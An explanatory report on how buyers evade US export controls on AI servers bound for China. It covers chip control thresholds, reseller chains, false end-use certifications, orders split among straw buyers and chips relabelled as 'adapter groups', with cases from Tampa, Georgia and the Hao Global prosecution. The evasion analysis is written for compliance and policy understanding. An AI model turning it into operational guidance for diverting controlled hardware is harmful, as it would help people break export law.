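# Reseller chains and false end-use declarations in the purchase of AI servers

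## Controlled servers, the companies that sell them, and what a seller must know

An AI server is a data-centre computer with several AI chips, commonly eight, that manufacturers sell as one unit. Companies use these servers to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, with the stated aim of keeping advanced computing out of weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover controlled goods when they leave the United States and when they later move between or within foreign countries.

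The restrictions depend on the customer as much as on the machine. For most of the period since 2022, an American company could sell an eight-chip server to a data-centre operator in Malaysia without a licence, while selling the same server to a firm in Shenzhen required one that BIS would almost certainly refuse. The seller rarely sees the data centre. It relies on the buyer's account of who will use the server and where, often given in a signed declaration called an end-use statement. A buyer secretly acting for a Chinese customer has an obvious reason to lie. Diversion occurs when the server goes to a user or country other than the declared one without the required licence.

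### Which chips and servers the rules cover

Each entry on the BIS list of controlled goods has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain them. Codes ending in ".z", such as 5A002.z and 5A992.z, cover products that contain a controlled chip but are listed elsewhere because of another feature, usually encryption.

*Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) is a BIS special agent's affidavit supporting a charge of conspiracy to smuggle against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn. Its account of Gong's conduct is an allegation, but its summary of the export rules is useful whether or not the allegation is proved. It places Nvidia's A100 chip under 3A090.a, H100 and H200 units and the eight-chip A100 board under 4A090.a, and Super Micro servers fitted with A100 boards under 5A002.z. All of them need a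 licence for China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, so building a chip into a server changes its code but does not remove the licence requirement.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. A technical note to the entry gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, where one such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chip makers usually advertise speeds with the doubling already included, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length.

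Nvidia rates the H100 version used in eight-chip servers at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia also gives a faster figure for matrices with many zeros, but the formula ignores it. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar estimate by the news site TechCrunch, that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 each.

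The threshold for control is 4,800. An H100 has more than three times that, while the older A100 is only slightly above it, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) reaches 5.92. Without that second test, a designer could avoid the controls by offering smaller chips for customers to use in larger numbers. After the 2022 restrictions, Nvidia developed chips specifically for China, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November 2023, adjusted the limits to cover them.

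The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, but US law applies the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so the factory's location makes little difference. The advanced computing version of this rule applies worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

### What China may lawfully buy

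Chinese companies can buy some of these products if the exporter obtains a licence. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications for chips of this class under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant could justify approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory, fits within both limits, as does AMD's MI325X.

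The applicant must certify that the export will not delay any order from a US customer, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen remote users of the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check the chips before each shipment leaves, though it may test only a sample.

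This easing applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports from a third country and for sales to the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with H200 servers in stock therefore has no realistic prospect of a licence to send them to Shenzhen, even though Nvidia might get one for the same chips.

BIS approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies on these terms between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But Beijing imposed its own limits to favour domestic chips, so approval did not guarantee delivery. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed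 allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 units, outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters figure in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the US government never agreed.

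In December 2026 there is little lawful trade, because the main supplier is not shipping. BIS still reviews applications for H200-class chips case by case and presumes denial for anything faster. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the agency's November 2026 rule left this split in place.

### From chip designer to data centre

Nvidia designs chips and TSMC makes them. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell buy the chips, usually already mounted on a board of eight, and add ordinary processors, memory, networking, cooling and a case. They sell some of the finished servers directly to the largest cloud companies. Many others go to a distributor, a wholesaler that carries several makers' products, and then to a reseller, which deals with the customer. The customer is typically a data-centre operator, which may run AI models itself or rent the servers out by the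 hour, in which case the people using the chips are a further step away. Each sale in this chain is called a tier.

There are good commercial reasons to sell servers through distributors and resellers. An eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a maker that wants payment within weeks may not want to lend that sum to a young company in another country. A distributor will, because lending against stock is a large part of its business. A local reseller is also better placed than a manufacturer in California to clear the goods through customs, install them in a building with enough power and cooling, and bring a spare part when a board fails. When chips are short, makers serve their largest standing customers first, so a small operator may get its servers sooner from a distributor that already holds an allocation. The presence of a little-known trading company in the middle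 of a sale is therefore no evidence of wrongdoing.

A chain of resellers also limits what each company knows about the others, so a supplier that stops selling to a buyer may not stop its customers from doing so. In October 2025, Nvidia decided to block sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities had been investigating since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress in December 2026 that he may not have told the company's customers in Southeast Asia about the decision. Some of them may have kept selling equipment containing Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, Khaleej Times reported, citing the committee's summary of his testimony. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

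### The parties and the export filing

Suppose a server maker in California sells fifty machines to a distributor in Singapore for delivery to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The shipment out of the United States is an export. If the data centre's owner later sends the machines to Hong Kong, that is a reexport, the movement of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the owner sells them to another company in Johor, that is an in-country transfer. The EAR can require a licence for any of these, and the regulations bind the Malaysian owner as well as the Californian maker.

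The rules also name the role each company plays. In this example the Singaporean distributor is the purchaser, the party that agreed to buy. A freight company that receives the crates at the port and sends them on is an intermediate consignee. The company that takes delivery in Johor is the ultimate consignee. The end user is whoever finally receives and uses the servers. Often the ultimate consignee is also the end user, but if the company in Johor is a reseller, the end user is somebody else, whom the maker may know only by name or not at all.

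The US government learns of the sale mainly through a filing called the Electronic Export Information. The exporter submits it through a system run by US customs or authorises an agent, usually the freight forwarder, to do so. According to O'Neill, a filing is compulsory for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. It states what the goods are, their value and control code, the ultimate consignee and the country of final destination. Exporters must also classify the consignee, and "reseller" is one of the permitted answers. The person who files certifies electronically that the contents are true, and knowingly filing false information is a federal crime.

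Much of the filing's content still comes from further down the chain, because a forwarder generally enters what the exporter supplies, and the exporter gets its information about the destination from the buyer. The filing is also a declaration, so an exporter who believes that no licence is required does not wait for approval. It does not cover every sale of a controlled server. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States falls under the EAR but produces no US export filing.

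### What counts as knowledge

A seller who has been lied to may still be liable under the EAR. The regulations define knowledge to include both positive knowledge of a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true. Investigators can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. If a sales manager can see that a customer has no data centre and chooses not to ask where two hundred servers will go, that choice can be evidence of knowledge.

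BIS's guidance for exporters lets a seller rely on what the customer tells it unless there is a red flag. This is the bureau's term for a sign that the goods may be going to an improper user or place, and the seller must look into it before proceeding. The guidance also tells companies not to blind themselves, for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from mentioning the real destination. BIS has added examples of red flags over the years, including eight in a December 2024 rule that Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises. The standard works reasonably well against careless buyers, but a careful one with a plausible company and consistent paperwork may give an honest seller no red flag to investigate.

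The EAR forbid anyone, including warehouses, banks and freight companies, to sell, store, transport, finance or otherwise service goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The smuggling statute used to charge Gong applies to people who act fraudulently or knowingly. BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, but a criminal case depends on what the defendant understood at the time.

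Knowledge can be hard to establish. O'Neill describes an interview with a worker who said he had relabelled boxes of Nvidia products for Gong. He said Gong never told him the purpose, but he suspected that "it was not a good thing", and he had watched videos explaining that such products could not go to China. The definition of knowledge seems designed for people in roughly this position, who have a fair idea of what is going on and do not ask.

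### Why the declared destination mattered so much before November 2026

Until 19 November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes both requirements as in force just before the rules changed. Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 40, so a sale to a company in either country generally needed no licence if the company had no Chinese parent and the seller had no knowledge that the servers were going on to China.

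In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that never operated in practice. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about which parts of the rule remained valid.

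When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS and other federal agencies examine the customer before the goods leave. If no licence is needed, the exporter makes that judgement alone. A buyer of fifty servers who named Johor instead of Shenzhen as the destination therefore avoided a government review that would probably have ended in refusal. Officials could still open a crate at a US port or visit the data centre months later, but to get the servers shipped, a buyer with a false story only had to convince a seller or find one who preferred not to ask. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this arrangement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where sales now need a licence unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

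## How resellers in a row hide the final buyer

Each seller in a chain knows little beyond its own supplier and customer, so a buyer that cannot get a licence can use resellers to hide its involvement.

In an invented example, a server maker in California sells to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells to a small trading firm in Johor. The trading firm is secretly buying for a company in Shenzhen, but it tells the reseller that the servers are for a data centre in Johor. The reseller repeats this to the distributor, which repeats it to the maker. The table shows what each party then knows.

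| Party | Its customer | Stated end user | Delivery address | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Distributor | Data centre in Johor | Warehouse in Singapore | Distributor |
| Distributor | Reseller | Data centre in Johor | Warehouse in Kuala Lumpur | Reseller |
| Reseller | Trading firm | Data centre in Johor | Building in Johor | Trading firm |
| Trading firm | Company in Shenzhen | Data centre in Johor, which it knows is false | Site in Shenzhen | Company in Shenzhen |
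| Hidden buyer | None | Knows that it is the real end user | Its own site in Shenzhen | Pays the trading firm |

The company in Shenzhen drops out of the record when the trading firm places its order with the reseller. The three sellers' records are accurate except for the named end user, which none of them can check from its own books. The distributor did buy from the maker, and the reseller did pay the distributor, so an auditor would find that the invoices match the bank statements.

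The trading firm also hides where the money comes from. The reseller sees a payment from a Malaysian customer. If the company in Shenzhen paid it directly, the reseller would see a transfer from China and might ask about it. The server maker receives its money from a distributor it may have dealt with for years.

### Why more sellers do not mean more scrutiny

With three sellers in the chain, there seem to be three chances to notice that the story is false. Suppose, for illustration, that each seller has a 30% chance of spotting it. If these chances are independent, the story gets past all three with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the sellers would catch about 66% of false stories.

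But if all three sellers rely on the same end-use statement, their checks will tend to succeed or fail together. A document that convinces the reseller will probably convince the distributor too, because the distributor reads a copy of it. The share they catch then stays near 30%, however many sellers handle the order.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that half of all false stories are crude and each seller has a 60% chance of spotting one of these, while the other half are too well prepared for anyone to spot from the papers. Each seller still catches 30% of false stories on average. Together, the three sellers catch 94% of the crude stories and none of the others, or 47% overall. In this example, extra sellers help only against the crude stories.

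Sellers have some reasons not to look beyond the end-use statement. A reseller may not want to introduce its customer to its distributor, because the distributor could sell to the customer directly at a lower price. The distributor may therefore accept a signed form instead of calling the data centre. Sellers may also assume that someone else in the chain has checked the customer. The maker may assume that the reseller has met the customer, while the reseller may take the maker's approval of the order as a sign that somebody has examined it.

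If one of the three sellers is in on the scheme, that seller will not report it. If the two honest sellers each have an independent 30% chance of catching the scheme, the share caught falls from 66% to 51%. With only one honest seller, it falls to 30%. Adding a tier can therefore reduce scrutiny if the new company replaces an honest seller or stands between an honest seller and the customer.

### The Tampa case

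Prosecutors in Florida allege that a group used a company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips for customers in China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names four defendants: Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen of Tampa, Cham Li of California, and Brian Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama. Agents arrested all four on 19 November 2025. No plea or sentence appears to have been reported since, so what follows is the prosecution's unproved account.

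Ho and Li owned and controlled the Tampa company, Janford Realtor LLC. Despite its name, it never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors describe it as a front company, one that buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. Ho may have realised that a property firm was an odd customer for AI chips. He tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

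Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Ho, Li and Chen allegedly found buyers in China before ordering chips through Janford and another American company, which the indictment does not name. One of their several suppliers was Raymond's company, which had a licence to sell Nvidia products. Tom's Hardware identifies it as Bitworks and reports that it acquired the hardware legally before selling it to Janford.

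Prosecutors count four exports, all planned to go through Malaysia or Thailand. The first two took a total of 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, enough to fill 50 servers with eight chips each. The other two involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips, and 50 H200 chips. Law enforcement stopped both before they were complete. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the H200s reached China. This is probably a mistake, because the Justice Department lists them among the exports that agents stopped, and prosecutors are asking the court to order their forfeiture.

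The money also came from China. The Justice Department alleges that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from there to fund the scheme. FOX 13 reports that the group made a similar sum, but money sent to pay for chips is not profit. According to Maruccia, Janford paid Raymond's company $2 million, and the payments to Raymond and the other suppliers originated in China. Any supplier that could see that origin on its bank statement had a reason to ask who the real customer was.

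John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, accused the group of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities". He did not describe the contracts, so it is unclear whether the group meant them for suppliers, freight companies or customs officers. The defendants allegedly knew that the chips needed a licence for China, never applied for one and lied about where the goods were going.

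The Justice Department did not explain what first led investigators to Janford. It named Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS as the agencies involved. Agents stopped the last two exports, so they must have known about at least part of the scheme while it was still running.

Ho faces four counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the EAR, while Raymond faces two and Li and Chen one each. These differing counts suggest that prosecutors do not hold each man responsible for every shipment. All four also face charges of smuggling and of conspiracy to launder money. Tom's Hardware calls Raymond the leader of the operation, though Ho faces the most charges.

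If the allegations about Raymond are true, the Chinese customers were already missing from the record when his company bought the chips. His suppliers would have seen a licensed dealer in Alabama buying them to resell. A sale within the United States ordinarily requires no export licence or filing, so the suppliers had no foreign end user to check. If Janford had instead deceived Raymond, the customers would have been left off the record one tier later, but his suppliers would have had the same information.

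### Two orders for Thailand

A case in Georgia shows more clearly what a seller asked and was told. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand. They filed the charges as criminal complaints, which come before any indictment. In May, Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges. The law presumes all three men innocent.

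English ran a technology distributor in Georgia, Kelly had a consulting business in New York, and Zheng had a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. From May 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, they planned to buy servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai businesses. Prosecutors did not name the seller, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies it as probably Super Micro, because the model number on a purchase order in the court papers matches one of its servers. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro in the case.

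In October 2023, English, who claimed to represent a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or to any other country with heightened export requirements.

Someone, apparently the seller, had also asked for background information. In June 2023 Kelly wrote in a group chat, "They just need more details about your company, customers, revenue, etc." He pointed out that a large competitor had a good website, company presentations and quarterly earnings reports. English replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier.

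The purchase order that CRN describes is dated 29 December 2023 and covers only 232 servers for $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. At that price, 600 servers would cost about $160 million, most of the value of the October order, so the December document may have covered a first instalment.

English paid the seller more than $20 million in January 2024. The order still needed a compliance review, and in an email about the review, he asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. It also told English that American companies could not sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China.

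The company that designed the chips, evidently Nvidia, carried out its own review in early February and could not verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees told the seller they were suspicious, and the seller put the order on hold and refunded the payment, CRN reports.

In April, English tried again in the name of a second Thai company. He asked for 500 servers and signed an End User Certification naming that company as the end user. CRN describes the request as 500 chips, which would be a much smaller order. This order failed too, for reasons the Justice Department does not give, and the men received nothing from either order.

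Between the two attempts, Kelly drafted a message to recruit new partners who could find customers or "act as a pass through partner for customers in China". The second role closely describes a reseller tier whose purpose is to hide the buyer. He also promised profits of millions of dollars per order. Zheng replied within half an hour, telling him not to mention China because it would attract the US government's attention.

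By then BIS may have known about the plan, because in early 2024 it received an anonymous email accusing English's company of trying to send controlled goods to China, with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. The group chat was discovered two years later, when border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on 13 February 2026 and detained his phone and laptop. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. Its check helped to stop a sale in this case, but much of the evidence for the charges seems to have come from the screenshots and the phone.

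### Which assumption fits the cases

The checks on the Thai order were mostly independent because they did not all rely on the same document. The seller became suspicious because of the names on an email, while Nvidia tried to find the end user. Either check could work even if English's signed certification contained no obvious mistake. The seller's check depended partly on luck, since English himself had asked the seller to include Zheng on the email. A more careful buyer would have left Zheng off, and the seller might then have had little to go on besides the certification.

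The Tampa allegations fit the pessimistic assumption better. Raymond's suppliers could rely on his standing as a licensed dealer, and an ordinary domestic sale would not have required them to check whether he had a customer in China. Another supplier above them would have had the same limited view. The group allegedly got 400 chips to China before investigators stopped the later shipments.

Two cases are too few to show how often sellers catch a false story, and court records are a biased sample because a chain that deceives everyone produces no case. The two cases do support a distinction between sellers that only collect a signed form and sellers that look for their own evidence. When sellers only collect a form, the 30% figure in the illustration is the better guide to how a chain behaves. The 66% figure applies only if each seller checks something the others have not, such as where a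 payment came from or whether the data centre exists.

Even good checks may not stop a buyer who can keep trying. If a chain catches 66% of false stories and a failed attempt does not make the next one harder, a buyer who makes three separate attempts has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.657³) of succeeding at least once. English allegedly returned to the same seller with a different Thai company about three months after the seller had questioned his first order. Another buyer could have gone to a seller that had never heard of him, or split the order among several companies at the same time.

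Sellers could make it harder for rejected customers to try again elsewhere by telling each other whom they have rejected. Nvidia may not have told its own customers when it decided to block sales to Megaspeed.

### When an intermediary is liable

A reseller in such a chain may be deceived, may avoid asking who the final buyer is, or may take part in the scheme. Its invoices could look the same in all three cases. Under the EAR, its liability depends largely on whether it had knowledge of the scheme.

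A buyer named Hsu stated in a plea agreement that he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for around $160 million, through a firm called Hao Global. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. A seller deceived in this way lacks knowledge, unless it ignored red flags.

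An intermediary that avoids asking has a weaker defence. Suppose the reseller in Kuala Lumpur knows that the trading firm has no data centre, has seen it receive money from Shenzhen, and still accepts the statement about Johor without asking questions. Nobody has told the reseller the truth, but its failure to ask could count as evidence that it knew. Investigators would first have to prove that it had seen these warning signs, which is difficult if its staff never wrote them down.

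In one message, English asked for a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on and said that he could not risk losing his partnership with the supplier, CRN reports. A defence lawyer could present this as an honest dealer's caution, but a prosecutor could argue that English already suspected the truth and wanted a document to protect himself.

A written assurance is of little use to someone who has good reason to disbelieve it. The Justice Department argues that all three men knew where the servers would go, citing a July 2023 message in which Zheng discussed what the chips were worth in China. By April 2024 English had also received the seller's email about Zheng's company and the ban on sales to Chinese businesses. If he then signed a second certification for the same scheme, as prosecutors allege, he would have difficulty claiming that he had been deceived.

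Prosecutors can most easily show that an intermediary knew of a scheme when they can prove it took part. They accuse Raymond of supplying chips to Ho for illegal export, which would make his company a willing participant. They make a similar allegation against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, whom they charged in October 2026. Lui and others allegedly used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations against either man are true.

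The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to charges that included conspiring to violate export controls. The servers in that case allegedly went to China through a Southeast Asian buyer.

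## Splitting orders among straw buyers and relabelling the goods

A buyer that cannot get a licence can also hide by splitting its order among several straw buyers, which are companies that order goods as if for themselves while acting for someone else. Nobody who handles one part of the order then sees the total. Straw buyers can also buy through chains of resellers, so one scheme can use both methods.

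### Ten orders that look small

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants 160 AI servers. It recruits ten companies in Malaysia and Singapore, and each orders 16 servers with eight chips apiece. Each order contains 128 chips, about what a young AI company might buy for a small private cluster (a group of servers that work together on one task). The ten orders total 1,280 chips. At $266,330 a server, the price on the Thai purchase order in the Georgia case, each order costs about $4.3 million and the whole purchase about $42.6 million.

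What a seller could notice depends on how many of the orders it receives.

| | One manufacturer selling to all ten | Ten resellers with one order each |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,280 chips within a few weeks | 128 chips |
| Customer | Ten unfamiliar companies, perhaps all recently registered | One unfamiliar company |
| Delivery | Several orders going to the same warehouse or freight company | One ordinary address |
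| Paperwork | The same phone number, contact or wording on several forms | Nothing to compare it with |
| Payment | The same payer behind several orders | One payer |

A clerk at the manufacturer could find most of these overlaps by sorting the orders by address, but only if the manufacturer knows who the end users are. If it sells through distributors and records only their names, the ten orders look like the distributors' ordinary purchases. To find the overlaps, the resellers would have to compare customer lists with their competitors, which few would want to do.

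The US government is better placed than any reseller to detect an order split among straw buyers, because all exporters submit their filings to the same system. It could search that system for buyers that share an address or freight company, although it would miss servers that never passed through the United States.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a seller has a 30% chance of spotting a false order. If the Shenzhen company places one order for 160 servers, it has a 70% chance of getting all 1,280 chips and a 30% chance of getting none, for an average of 896. If it splits the order equally among ten resellers and nobody compares the orders, it can expect seven to succeed. The average is still 896 chips, but there is almost no risk of getting none. If sellers also checked small orders less closely, so that the chance of detection fell to 10% per order, the average would rise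 to 1,152 chips.

Now suppose all ten orders go to one manufacturer, which cancels every linked order as soon as it spots one. The chance that it spots at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the buyer would do much better with a single large order, which carries a 30% risk. Splitting would match that risk only if the manufacturer's chance of spotting each small order fell to about 3.5%. Some servers might leave before the manufacturer noticed the link, so these figures somewhat overstate how well it would do.

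### Hao Global's purchases

In Operation Gatekeeper, federal agents from several cities investigated a network of straw buyers and warehouses, and prosecutors in Houston brought the charges. On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, remain allegations.

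Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did no business until he began buying chips in October 2024. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that its address was a vacant office suite in Sugar Land. The company agreed to buy 3,872 H100 and 3,160 H200 chips for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). That many chips would have filled 879 eight-chip servers.

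Hao Global completed only part of this purchase. O'Neill states that the company bought at least $60 million of chips from one American supplier, while Covering Katy News reports that it paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China. The $160 million in most headlines is the value of everything Hsu exported or tried to export, most of which did not reach China.

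The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Hsu ordered 60 boards of H100 chips from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024 and told its compliance staff that the boards were for an end user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, but Hsu's answer left Lenovo with no foreign customer to check.

Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. On 12 November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect them, then sent shipping papers describing them as "Computer Servers". A courier took the boards to New York and flew them to Singapore, and from there they went to Hong Kong.

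The second purchase was for Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount on 300 boards worth $55.6 million. He told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. On 24 February, BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta. Their shipping information was incorrect and misclassified the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* (2025).

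Chinese companies supplied the money and, according to CyberScoop, sent Hsu business leads. The Justice Department traced more than $50 million in wire transfers to Hao Global back to China, much of it sent through companies in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. Lenovo's payments came from a customer in Texas, so Hao Global's bank was better placed than Lenovo to see that the previously dormant company had suddenly started receiving millions of dollars from Asia.

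### The warehouses in New York and New Jersey

After the detention in Atlanta, Hsu changed his route. His company arranged another pickup from Lenovo on 14 March 2025, and the chips arrived the next day at a warehouse in New York. The American logistics company that ran the warehouse was acting on instructions from a Chinese one. O'Neill reports that the Chinese company's orders usually gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally includes.

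Whenever goods arrived, the Chinese company sent "engineers" to test and inspect them. Trucks then took the pallets to another warehouse, leased by a New York shipping company. O'Neill alleges that the engineers' real job was to cover up Nvidia's name, and that Gong hired and directed them. The Wire China reports that Gong is a former IBM engineer whose Brooklyn company provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses.

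Gong allegedly organised the work in a group chat called "stick labels in warehouses" in translation, which had 20 to 30 members. One worker said he had done four or five of these jobs, that Gong paid him in cash or by cheque, and that the labels were always at the warehouse before he arrived. The labels carried the name "SANDKYAN", and agents searched for a brand or company of that name but found none. Labels on the outside of the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group".

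The New York shipping company used similar words in its export filings. From 12 March 2025 it declared goods as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board", stated that they needed no licence, and left the control code field blank. It declared the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's international airport. The filings listed the exporter as a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Agents found no valid bank account or business activity for the Colorado company, and its contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

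Agents also found a mid-March bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for a shipment, for three pallets of "adapter groups" addressed to the Hong Kong logistics company. The shipper's instructions and invoices listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". O'Neill believes the shipment consisted of Nvidia chips because the description resembled other false descriptions in the case. The inference is reasonable, but no agent opened the boxes to confirm it.

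The network used several routes. Shipping records show that Hao Global's purchases went through Singapore and Malaysia to China. The goods labelled as adapters went towards Canada, and investigators believe they continued to Hong Kong.

### How agents uncovered the relabelling

On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the American logistics company and learned that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on their way. The representative gave them delivery orders, identifying details of the engineers, and photographs of opened boxes of Nvidia products. The Wire China could not establish who first tipped off the agents. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the outlet that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart".

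The delivery orders did not describe the goods, but they carried "shipping marks", reference numbers that began with the letters SD. Agents found the same type of number in the group chat, where a member had posted a list of shipments with their arrival dates and the dates for work on them. In another message, Gong corrected the shipping mark for a batch of 30 units. These numbers let investigators connect the messages about labels to particular pallets.

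An undercover agent spent about an hour at the New Jersey warehouse on 12 May. He watched two men put Sandkyan labels over Nvidia's product codes and asked one of them, in Mandarin, why they were doing it. The man said it was for "export purposes". The agent said he had thought they were there to test the products, and the man told him the products had no problems.

When agents returned the next day, they found that the men had relabelled all the pallets from the day before and taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. The agents detained everything in the warehouse. The final inventory included 91 boards of H200 chips, 20 boards of A100 chips and 31 Super Micro servers, and BIS valued everything at about $30.3 million.

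### A million dollars to get the goods back

According to the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan (Fox, 2025), the people waiting for the pallets did not realise that the government had taken the goods, and thought the undercover agent was a thief. A man acting for them offered the agent $1 million to release the goods, but wanted an inspection before paying.

Yuan allegedly became involved at this point. He was an executive at Asiacom Americas, a Virginia company whose parent in Beijing works on data centres. Fox, a BIS special agent, alleges that Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them employees of his company. One of the organisers asked him to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or where the goods were going, and Yuan answered, "Alright."

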